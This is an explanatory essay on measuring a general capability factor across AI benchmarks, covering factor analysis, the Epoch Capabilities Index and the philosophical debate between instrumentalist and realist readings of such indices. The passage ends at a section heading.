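# Instrumentalist and realist readings of a general AI capability factor

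## What a general capability factor is

A general capability factor is a single number for each AI model, computed from the model's scores on many benchmarks, that accounts for most of what those scores have in common. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a set of graduate-level science questions or a list of software bugs to repair. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarize their scores. Researchers use these numbers to compare models released years apart, measure the speed of progress, and forecast future progress.

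Psychologists devised the method at the start of the twentieth century to study mental tests, and they have disagreed ever since about what the resulting number is.

### From a table of scores to one factor

An analyst starts with a table of scores that has one row for each AI model and one column for each benchmark. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, the analyst standardises each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. Each entry then shows how far a model is above or below the average for that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average of the row-by-row products of their standardised columns. It is 1 when the standardised columns are identical, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when models that do well on one benchmark tend to do badly on the other.

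Correlations among AI benchmarks are mostly positive and large. When every pair in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. In *benchmark correlations*, a chart that the research group Epoch AI built from its own database, the median rank correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and not much lower, at 0.68, for pairs of different kinds. Part of this agreement depends on which models are included. If they range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, almost any two benchmarks will rank them similarly.

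The simplest statistical account of a positive manifold is the one-factor model. It splits a standardised score on benchmark *i* into two parts:

score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × *g* + remainder*ᵢ*

Here *g* is the factor, and each AI model has one value of it, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is a latent variable, meaning that analysts infer it from the scores because they cannot observe it directly. The loading λ*ᵢ* is the correlation between benchmark *i*'s scores and the factor. The remainder covers everything that affects scores on that benchmark alone, such as a narrow skill, an odd answer format, or luck. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the multi-factor version, *x* = *Lf* + *e*, and applies it to AI benchmarks.

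The key assumption is that the remainders correlate neither with *g* nor with one another. Two benchmarks can then correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

This is enough to work an example by hand. Suppose a mathematics benchmark correlates 0.72 with a science benchmark and 0.63 with a coding benchmark, and that science and coding correlate 0.56. The one-factor model gives three equations:

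- λ(maths) × λ(science) = 0.72
- λ(maths) × λ(coding) = 0.63
- λ(science) × λ(coding) = 0.56

Multiplying the maths–science correlation (0.72) by the maths–coding correlation (0.63) and dividing by the science–coding correlation (0.56) cancels the science and coding loadings. This leaves λ(maths)² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the mathematics loading is 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.63 by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for science and 0.7 for coding, whose product matches the science–coding correlation of 0.56. The squared loadings are the shares of variance that the factor accounts for, which are 81% for mathematics, 64% for science and 49% for coding. Among AI models with the same value of *g*, the three benchmarks would not correlate.

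This fit is not evidence for the model, however, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, whatever produced them. A fourth benchmark makes the model testable, because four loadings must then account for six correlations. If the fourth benchmark has a loading of 0.6, it must correlate 0.54 with mathematics, 0.48 with science and 0.42 with coding. Another check uses only the correlations. Four benchmarks can be split into two pairs in three ways, and under a single factor, multiplying the two within-pair correlations must give the same product each time. Here, 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter on these methods, extends the same pattern to six tests, where six loadings must account for fifteen correlations.

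### Spearman's "something"

In *General Intelligence*, Charles Spearman (1904) was the first to infer a common factor from positive correlations among measures of ability. His subjects included boys at a preparatory school. He had their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical ability, and their results on a test of distinguishing two nearly identical tones. Every pair of measures correlated positively, from 0.40 for tones and music to 0.83 for classics and French. When the measures were arranged in a suitable order in a table, the correlations also decreased almost without exception towards the right and the bottom, much as a one-factor model predicts.

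Applying the check on pairs to Spearman's four school subjects gives products of about 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. They are close but not equal, as is typical of real data, and researchers have always had to judge how close is close enough.

Spearman wrote that a correlation too large for chance could be taken "to indicate and measure something common to both series". As one illustration, he noted that two men's fortunes will rise and fall together if both hold shares in the same stock. From the whole pattern of correlations he inferred that "there really exists a something" that might provisionally be called general intelligence. He was more guarded about what it was. His law refers to a common function "or group of Functions", and he left its psychological nature to later work.

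### Components and factors

AI researchers often get their single number from a different method, principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that captures the most variance in the table. It is a composite index, which can be computed whether or not it corresponds to anything in the AI models. uoepsy's *EFA vs PCA*, a page of teaching notes, gives socioeconomic status as an example. It combines facts about a family and need not exist separately from them.

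A common factor is a hypothesis about what produces the scores. The Personality Project chapter describes factors as causes of the observed variables and components as consequences of them. Factor analysis and component analysis give different figures for the three benchmarks above.

| Benchmark | Loading on the common factor | Correlation with the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.90 |
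| Science | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Coding | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Share of total variance | 65% | 76% |

Multiplying pairs of entries in the right-hand column gives 0.79, 0.75 and 0.73, all well above the true correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The component overshoots because it has to account for all the variance of each benchmark, including the part that no other benchmark shares. Kearns notes that principal component analysis, read as a factor model, sets every remainder to zero. An AI model's trouble with one benchmark's phrasing or answer format then lowers its estimated capability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, prefers common factors because components mix shared variance with variance specific to one benchmark.

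The factor has its own drawback, because an AI model's factor value can only be estimated, while its component score can be computed exactly. In the example, the best estimate from the three scores would correlate 0.94 with the factor, and the principal component would correlate 0.92 with it, so the two methods would rank AI models in nearly the same order. The methods differ much more in what they assume, and a reader could not tell from the ranking alone which assumption was used.

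Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a general capability component that accounts for about half the variance in recent AI models' benchmark scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 across the twelve benchmarks that make up most of the total weight.

### The first large result for language models

An early large-scale factor analysis of language models also came from psychometrics. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded scores for 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, which would have inflated the correlations, so they cut the sample to 591. They then assembled 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

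The correlations between the models' test scores were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73, whereas human test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. A composite of algebra and statistics questions had the highest loading on the factor, 0.96. Models' scores on the factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside a language model.

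Some of the gap between models and people probably comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that their benchmarks were very reliable, many with hundreds of questions, and that they were narrower than a full human battery, with no spatial tasks. Three of the twelve measures were composites of knowledge questions, and these composites correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were nearly one measure counted three times.

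A model with only a general factor fitted the data poorly. The researchers had expected four separate abilities beneath a general one, but that model failed to give a usable solution. They accepted a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with further structure in the scores. Later studies found positive manifolds at least as strong. Zhu reports a mean rank correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor with 75% of the variance across 10.

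Ilić and Gignac deliberately called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier argued that language models may show achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training, rather than intelligence, which would require success on problems that are new to them. In their 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the models show achievement or intelligence.

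### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Calculating the correlation between two benchmarks requires AI models with scores on both, but most tables of scores have many gaps. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark, after which it can't distinguish between them, and newer models often have scores only on newer benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores.

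Their solution, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), adapts item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI now computes the index from 41 benchmarks. The central formula is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps every expected score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

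The slope sets how fast scores rise around that midpoint. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A steep benchmark separates models well near its own difficulty and poorly everywhere else.

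Overlap between benchmarks puts the models on a common scale. Suppose an old model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, a new model has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, and every slope is 0.1. On the medium benchmark, the old model scores 20% and the new one 80%. By the formula, their capabilities are about 14 points below and 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, or 28 points apart. If the new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty equals the new model's capability. The old model would then be expected to score about 6% on the hard benchmark, although nobody tested it there. The real procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and gives each a range of plausible values. Epoch AI notes that a model's ECI can therefore shift slightly when new results for other models arrive.

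Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, changes no expected score. The formula therefore doesn't determine the scale, and someone has to fix it by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

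Here *C* plays the role that *g* plays in the one-factor model, except that the relationship is a curve rather than a straight line. A steep slope with little noise corresponds to a high loading. The formula assumes that one number can capture an AI model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case", as Ho and colleagues write. They adopted it because it was the simplest version to try and its results looked consistent with expert assessments.

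Two different situations could produce such results. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

An instrumentalist holds that a general capability factor is justified solely by how well it predicts, whether or not it corresponds to a real attribute of AI models. A realist holds that the factor is a valid measure of general capability only if AI models have such an attribute and differences in it cause the differences in their scores.

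## The instrumentalist case that prediction is justification enough

Many decisions about AI models require forecasts of how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tried it on. A company choosing a model to answer its customers' emails can look up benchmark scores, but no benchmark contains those emails, and testing every model on every task would be slow and expensive. A government planning for next year needs some idea of what models will do before anyone has trained them.

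A general capability index can forecast many benchmark scores from a few. Epoch AI calculates an ECI value for any model with at least four benchmark scores. From that value, the ECI formula gives an expected score on every other benchmark in the index, so four scores yield dozens of forecasts. Researchers can run the model on some of those other benchmarks and record how far off the forecasts were. After enough of these checks, the index has a known margin of error.

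An instrumentalist concludes that the index needs no further justification, because it predicts what people want to predict and they know how large its errors are likely to be. The argument does not assume a trait inside the models, so nobody has to show that one exists.

This is enough to support the modest conclusion that good forecasts justify using an index for forecasting. Insurers set premiums by postcode on the same basis, without assuming that postcodes cause burglaries. Instrumentalism goes further and holds that only predictive success could justify the index. That requires an extra premise, either that people want the index only for forecasting or that there is nothing else about it to get right. The best-known arguments for such a premise come from psychology, economics and the philosophy of science, and they support it to different degrees.

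### Quantities that only summarise

In the theory of electricity, a wire's resistance is a measure of how much current a given voltage will produce, but an electron is an entity, and claims about it go beyond any collection of meter readings. *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (MacCorquodale and Meehl, 1948) used this contrast to sort the concepts of learning theory. It proposed calling concepts like resistance "intervening variables" and concepts like the electron "hypothetical constructs".

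An intervening variable is defined only in words that reduce to observations, statements about it are correct if the observed laws hold, and its numerical value comes from grouping terms in the equations that fit the data. A hypothetical construct meets none of these three conditions, and it could be a mistake even if every observed law held. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that the only open question about an intervening variable is whether it is convenient, because it would be meaningless to accept the laws and reject the variable.

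Their main example was "habit strength", which the psychologist Clark Hull calculated from four experimental quantities, including the number of rewards and the delay before them. By their count, one could regroup the terms of Hull's equation into 15 sets of intervening variables without changing any prediction. But if Hull meant habit strength to be a state of the nervous system, his theory could be false even though the equation was right.

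By these conditions, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores is an intervening variable, because it is a weighted sum of the scores. An ECI value is also an intervening variable if it means only the number the fitting procedure returns. A common factor that causes the scores is a hypothetical construct. The same published number can be treated as either, depending on what people claim it represents.

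An intervening variable need not be arbitrary. Physicists can measure electric current by the silver it deposits or by the deflection of a needle, and MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that no definition guarantees the two measurements will agree. Similarly, researchers could compute one index from half the benchmarks and another from the rest. If the two indices ranked the models alike, that would be an empirical finding about AI models.

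MacCorquodale and Meehl limited their instrumentalism. They thought hypothetical constructs ought to be true, and would have found it hard to defend Hull's more ingenious hypotheses as mere shorthand for the facts. They support instrumentalism for a class of quantities whose only tests are prediction and convenience, but they do not show that every useful quantity belongs to that class.

### False assumptions and good predictions

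Ho and colleagues admit that the central assumption of the ECI, that one number can capture a model's capabilities, is false. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay on method that a false assumption need not count against a theory. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki takes the essay's basic thesis to be that economists should judge theories by their predictions and not by their assumptions. A theory does badly on this test if its predictions fail more often than those of an alternative.

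One of Friedman's examples was the formula for the distance an object falls in a vacuum. It works well for a ball dropped from a roof through air but fails badly for a feather. The air pressure is the same in both cases, so checking for a vacuum isn't enough to show where the formula works. People have to find that out by trying it, and Friedman regarded the record of where it works as part of the hypothesis.

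The assumption that one number can summarise capability may likewise be harmless for general-purpose models but seriously misleading for others. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. Such a model, like the feather in this example, would be a case where the simplifying assumption fails.

Friedman is known as an instrumentalist, but Mäki finds strong anti-instrumentalist elements in his essay. Friedman wrote that the relevant question about assumptions is whether they are "sufficiently good approximations" for the purpose, and that we answer it by testing the theory's predictions. On Mäki's reading, a successful prediction is then indirect evidence that the assumptions are roughly true, a view realists would welcome. The essay therefore supports testing an index by its predictions more than it supports the claim that nothing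 else matters.

### Using a theory without believing it

In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a more careful position, constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* reports his view that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. It does not require believing that the theory's unobservable entities exist.

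Unlike earlier instrumentalists, who reinterpreted talk of electrons so that it no longer implied that electrons exist, van Fraassen took such talk literally. In his view, a theory of electrons is true only if electrons exist, but a scientist can use it while remaining agnostic about whether they do.

In AI, an instrumentalist of the older kind likewise treats "this model has more general capability" as another way of predicting higher scores. Someone who follows van Fraassen can grant that the claim refers to a real trait and may be true, but adds that people can use the index without deciding whether the claim is true. This second position is easier to defend because evidence that the trait exists wouldn't count against it.

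The position is still demanding, because empirical adequacy covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. Fully accepting an index on these terms means believing that it will fit scores that don't exist yet. Few people would believe that without reservations, since every index fails to fit some existing scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply to this kind of worry, which is that acceptance comes in degrees, and a scientist can largely accept a theory that fits most of what it should.

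In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson applies van Fraassen's view to psychological testing. The philosopher S. B. Hood had argued that researchers who model test scores as effects of a hidden ability, and then test that model, must think that evidence could in principle justify belief in the ability. Otherwise they would have little reason to choose that model, because models without a hidden cause can also capture the data. Peterson replies that the researchers need only think that evidence could justify belief in the model's empirical adequacy.

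Peterson's evidence is a 12-item questionnaire about psychological needs at work, with a sample of 1,200. One rule of thumb about loadings leads to a three-factor model with all 12 items, and another leads to one with only six. Both models fit by the usual standards, scoring 0.946 and 0.998 on a common index where 0.9 or more counts as acceptable. Peterson treats the two models as incompatible. If good fit justified belief in a model's truth, researchers would be justified in believing both that the six-item model is true and that it is false.

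The example doesn't quite establish this. The 12-item model implies the same grouping for the six items that the shorter model keeps, so a realist could accept both. A realist could also say that when two rivals fit equally well, the data do not yet justify belief in either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this style of argument among the poor ones for constructive empiricism, partly because the same reasoning would rule out belief in empirical adequacy. Present evidence fits "adequate to everything observed so far" just as well as "adequate to everything observable". These objections don't undermine Peterson's more modest claim that people can choose, test and use a factor model while suspending judgement about the factor.

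Peterson concedes that researchers cannot use empirical adequacy to choose between two models that are both empirically adequate. They then use practical criteria, such as the length of the questionnaire or whether a model has held up in cross-validation. For an AI index, performance on new data matters most, because a good fit to existing scores does not show that the index can predict new ones.

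### What the view demands

An instrumentalist who justifies the index only by its predictions has to support the claim that it "predicts well" by specifying what it predicts, for which models, compared with what, and with how much error.

An instrumentalist has to specify what the index is meant to predict, because it might forecast scores on exam questions accurately and be useless for predicting performance on month-long software projects. The instrumentalist also has to specify which models the index covers, just as Friedman's formula has to come with a list of the objects it suits. Correlations among general-purpose language models may not hold for specialised models or for models trained in some new way.

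Training compute is the obvious baseline for judging a capability index's predictions. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* examined 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of training compute, and found aggregate performance moderately predictable from compute alone. Where developers disclose their training compute, an index that requires running benchmarks ought to predict better than compute does.

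The error must be measured on held-out scores, which the analysts did not use to fit the index. Hiding random entries in a table tests whether the index can fill gaps among familiar models. Forecasters need to predict how later and stronger models will score, so a fairer test holds out those models' scores.

Instrumentalists must also be ready to drop the single index if two numbers predict better by enough to justify the added complexity. A realist could reasonably keep a factor that predicts slightly worse because they believe it is the one that exists.

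### Comparing models and following progress

A few entries from a 2025 Epoch AI data table show why people want an index. They cover three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (much harder problems). A dash means Epoch's table has no score.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B (July 2023) | 17% | – | – | 98 |
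| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| GPT-5, medium setting (August 2025) | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common here, but GPT-4 links them. The actual index had 39 benchmarks at the time and many more connections. An instrumentalist reads the 52-point gap between the two models as a set of predictions that anyone could test, such as Llama 2-7B's score on OTIS Mock AIME or GPT-5's on GSM8K.

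GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score on GSM8K in 2023. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so anyone tracking progress for longer has to combine several.

Forecasting is a harder test of an index, because the target may be unlike the index's components. Epoch AI reports, for example, that when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. As long as a relationship like this holds, people could use it to turn an abstract score into a forecast about the work a model can do.

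### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gave an early and unusually thorough demonstration of such forecasting in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Researchers usually forecast performance by training one family of models at several sizes and extending the trend, which few can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead took 77 existing models from 21 families and compiled their scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability.

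They then ran a principal component analysis. The first component, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much they gained from the same compute, which helps to explain why compute is a poor measure for comparing models from different families.

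To forecast a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the component scores:

expected score = σ(β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α)

*S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are a model's three component scores. The weights β and the constant α come from models already tested on the task. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve on weaker models and checked it on stronger ones.

| What they forecast | Models held out | Baseline | Result |
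|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly with scale, such as three-digit subtraction | Those with more training compute than Llama-2-7B (a quarter of that for arithmetic) | Training compute, model size | Accurate, with much lower error than the baselines |
| Two benchmarks of models acting as agents over many steps | The top 10%: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, GPT-4 on the other | None, because developers had not disclosed compute | Accurate |
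| School mathematics with and without two techniques, step-by-step reasoning and voting among several answers | 30 models, after fitting on 47 | Training compute, model size | Accurate, with the baselines less reliable |

The first test is the most impressive. Many researchers had thought that these abilities appeared too abruptly to predict. With more models plotted, the jumps became steep but smooth curves, and scores from models barely above chance were often enough to predict where the rise would occur. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before the next generation of models came out. Four months later they checked the formulas against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1-405B, and the forecasts held up. The agent result is weaker evidence because it was tested on only one or two held-out models and not compared with a baseline.

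This study meets the instrumentalist's demands better than most, but it fits awkwardly with a single general factor. Ruan and colleagues used three components because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, and they weighted them differently for each task, with programming scores counting heavily for agents, for example. An instrumentalist should therefore accept that the best summary in 2024 had three numbers. The researchers' labels for the components, "general", "reasoning" and "programming", are optional because, as with Hull's equation, one could mix the three into a different set of three and get identical forecasts.

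Ruan and colleagues do not call themselves instrumentalists. They come closest to that view when they write that the capabilities they describe are "not latent variables to be estimated" but functions of observable scores. Elsewhere they hypothesise that a small set of capabilities exists and that performance depends on it.

Later work has changed the method in two ways. Their table was more than 99% complete, whereas Ho and colleagues' method for the ECI can handle a table that is four-fifths empty, but it goes back to a single number for each model. Zhu (2026) and Kearns (2026) use common factors instead of principal components. The original eight benchmarks would also need replacing, since they included GSM8K.

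### A "broad, underlying capability"

People who build indices often don't talk like instrumentalists. In its FAQ, Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". It also says there that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves". The two remarks are compatible, because a real quantity can have a scale set by convention. But "underlying" suggests that something lies beneath the scores, and instrumentalists have to say what they would replace it with.

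Epoch AI suggests interpreting an ECI value as a set of expected benchmark scores. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are the two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. The formula gives a model at 150, GPT-5's value, about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. It gives a model at 130, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's value, about 23% and 4%. On this reading, "GPT-5 has more underlying capability" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet means that its expected scores are higher on these and the other benchmarks in the index, and probably on similar ones not yet included.

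Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, "so that we overestimate the capabilities of some models". This warning is harder to paraphrase in instrumentalist terms, because if an ECI value merely summarises scores, it is hard to see what there is to overestimate. The instrumentalist can answer that forecasts for such a model will be too high on benchmarks its developer did not optimise for, which anyone can check by running the model on new tests. Realists reply that all talk of measurement error presupposes a trait being measured.

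Followers of van Fraassen don't need a paraphrase. In his view, scientists who use a theory can immerse themselves in its language and speak as if it were true, without believing all of it. They risk forgetting that they are doing so. MacCorquodale and Meehl described how this happened with "libido", which psychoanalysts introduced as a general name for sexual needs. Psychoanalysts later said that libido flowed, was dammed up and turned into anxiety, treating it as a substance with causal powers without acknowledging the change. The meaning of "general capability" could shift in the same way. On the instrumentalist reading, it is circular to say that a model did well on the benchmarks in the index because its general capability is high, since "high" summarises those same scores.

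By adopting this paraphrase, the instrumentalist gives up an explanation of the pattern, and with it a reason to expect the pattern to continue. If one trait produces the scores, it should also affect scores on unfamiliar tasks that draw on it. If scores rise together only because developers improve many separate abilities at once, a change in what customers want could break the pattern. The instrumentalist can't appeal to the trait to rule this out. They can only go by how well the index predicted scores on earlier tasks when those tasks were new, and they must allow a wider margin of error for tasks that are less like the earlier ones.

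## The realist case that a measure needs something to measure

Realists think that calling a capability index a measurement assumes there is something for it to measure. The fullest version of this argument comes from psychometrics. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) concluded that factor analysis and item response theory are hard to justify unless the latent variable is a real attribute that exists whether or not anyone tests for it. They had intelligence and personality tests in mind, but general capability factors and the ECI come from the same kinds of equations.

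### Three senses of "latent variable"

Borsboom and colleagues point out that researchers use the term "latent variable" for two different things. In the formal sense, it is a symbol in a set of equations, such as *g* in the one-factor model or *C* in the ECI formula. Mathematicians can work out what the equations imply without any data, and nothing about the world follows from their results. In the empirical sense, it is a number that an analyst can always compute from test scores, usually as a weighted sum, and nothing about it is hidden.

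The main formal assumption is local independence, which means that scores on different tests are unrelated among test-takers with the same value of the latent variable. Suppose 200 AI models, half strong and half weak, attempt two tasks.

| Models | Solve task A | Solve task B | Solve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strong | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| 100 weak | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| All 200 | 120 | 100 | 78 |

Of the strong models that solve task A, 80% also solve task B, the same as the rate for all strong models. For weak models, both rates are 20%. Once we know a model's group, its result on task A doesn't help predict its result on task B. Among all 200 models, however, 65% of those that solve task A also solve task B, compared with 28% of those that fail task A. This correlation is entirely due to the difference between strong and weak models.

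Researchers who fit a latent variable model look for a variable that does for real scores what the labels "strong" and "weak" do here. Finding one doesn't prove it corresponds to anything. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses, scored as right and wrong answers, fit a standard item response model perfectly. They also note that a model with five continuous factors implies the same averages and correlations as a model with six distinct types of people.

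Analysts connect the formal and empirical senses when they call a weighted sum an "estimate" of the latent variable. An IQ score must be an estimate of something in the world, since it isn't an estimate of a Greek letter, and the ontological sense of "latent variable" refers to that something. Realists take it to be an attribute that exists independently of testing. Operationalists hold that there is nothing beyond the computed number. Constructivists regard the latent variable as a product of the human mind, and Borsboom and colleagues count van Fraassen's empiricism as a constructivist view.

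### One scale for different tests

Operationalists equate a concept with the procedure for measuring it, so different procedures define different concepts. Borsboom and colleagues consider a test with three questions, *a*, *b* and *c*. For an operationalist, *a* and *b* together define one variable and *b* and *c* define another, so an operationalist cannot even say that all three questions measure the same thing. Adaptive testing is also puzzling on this view, because a computer gives people different questions and then places everyone on one scale.

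The ECI also places models such as Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 on one scale, even though they were tested on different benchmarks. A strict operationalist would have to say that the index measures a new quantity every time Epoch AI adds a benchmark.

Instrumentalists need not be operationalists, though. They can say that the two models belong on one scale because the same formula predicts both models' scores. Borsboom and colleagues separately object that instrumentalism gives no principled reason to prefer one set of weights to another, and so no reason to take the weights from a theory of latent variables if the number is only a convenience. An instrumentalist can answer that the best weights are those that best predict held-out scores. The objection is stronger against people who take their weights from a factor model and never check its predictions.

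Their argument against constructivism uses pairs of models that fit any data equally well. In their example, one model has a single latent variable and the other has two correlated ones. If "true" means only "fits the data", assuming that either model is true means assuming that the other is too. A researcher could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one.

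Borsboom and colleagues admit that this might not bother a constructivist. They claim to have shown only that realism is the natural interpretation of these methods, and leave open whether another is possible. Followers of van Fraassen have a good reply, because he never redefined truth as fit. They can suppose that the two-variable model is literally true, work out the correlation on that supposition, and remain agnostic about whether the variables exist.

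### Estimates and errors

Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and a psychologist concludes that he is more intelligent. Latent variable theory allows that this conclusion may be wrong, and can even give the probability of error. Borsboom and colleagues argue that nobody can be wrong about John and Jane unless there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. The same seems to apply to AI models. If two models have ECI values of 148 and 151 with wide margins of error, an analyst might warn that their true order could be the reverse, which seems to presuppose that they have a true order.

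Borsboom and colleagues consider two ways of avoiding this conclusion. One is to use Bayesian statistics, in which analysts begin by spreading their belief over the possible values of a quantity. But because the probabilities must add up to 1, a Bayesian starts out certain that the quantity has one of those values. The other is to say that all models are false anyway, as Ho and colleagues concede about their own. A realist can agree, since a model can misdescribe something only if that thing exists, and someone who defends the model as approximately true is still a realist.

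A better instrumentalist answer is that error is the gap between a forecast and an outcome. If the ECI formula forecasts a score of 59% on a benchmark and the model scores 52%, the error is 7 percentage points, which can be stated without mentioning a hidden quantity. Similarly, ranking a model at 151 above one at 148 is wrong if the model at 148 goes on to do better on most new benchmarks.

Even if estimation requires a true value, that value need not be a cause. Statisticians can estimate the average height of a country's adults from a sample, and they can get it wrong. There is a true average, but it doesn't cause any person's height. Similarly, a capability index could estimate an AI model's average score over a very large pool of tasks, with the benchmarks as a sample from that pool. *Reflective measurement models, behavior domains, and common causes* (2013) contrasts a score as a composite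 over a domain of behaviours with a score as the effect of a common cause, and asks whether one variable could be both.

The argument from error therefore supports the claim that there is a fact for the index to get right, but doesn't show that one trait produces the scores. An instrumentalist who relies on a pool of tasks must still say which tasks belong in the pool, because a different one could rank the models differently.

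### Causes and ingredients

In a reflective model, the attribute causes the scores. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of a dominance questionnaire, where being dominant leads people to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader". In a formative model, the scores make up the attribute, as income and education make up socioeconomic status. Someone's socioeconomic status goes up because they got a pay rise, not the other way around.

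The equations run in opposite directions:

- Reflective: score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × attribute + remainder*ᵢ*
- Formative, in its simplest version: index = *w*₁ × score₁ + *w*₂ × score₂ + …

A reflective model, unlike a formative one, requires realism because it treats the factor as a cause, and something that doesn't exist can't cause anything. With a formative model of socioeconomic status, researchers can use it to predict health, and can test whether it works as a single variable for that purpose, without being realists about it.

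The difference matters when one score changes on its own. Suppose a developer trains an AI model on the leaked answers to one benchmark, and its score there rises by 40 points while its other scores stay the same. On a formative reading, the index should rise because one of its components has. On a reflective reading, the model is no more capable than before, so any increase in its estimated capability is a mistake. Epoch AI's warning about overestimating such models is easy to understand on the reflective reading.

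The ECI formula is reflective in form, since it derives the score from the capability, whereas a principal component is formative. Borsboom (2006) complains in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* that psychologists confuse the two. Personality researchers had repeatedly found five principal components in their data and interpreted them as biologically based tendencies that cause behaviour. When some of them fitted a true five-factor model to tests designed around those components, it fitted badly, and they blamed the fitting method. Similarly, AI researchers who find one large component in a table of benchmark scores haven't yet tested whether the scores have a common cause.

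Fitting a reflective model is a better test, but it isn't enough to establish causation either. In a commentary on Borsboom's article, Willem Heiser doubted that factor scores were any safer to interpret as causes than principal components. He partly blamed psychometricians for such interpretations, because their diagrams of variables joined by arrows may have given psychologists false hope of discovering causes without controlled interventions.

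### What makes a test valid

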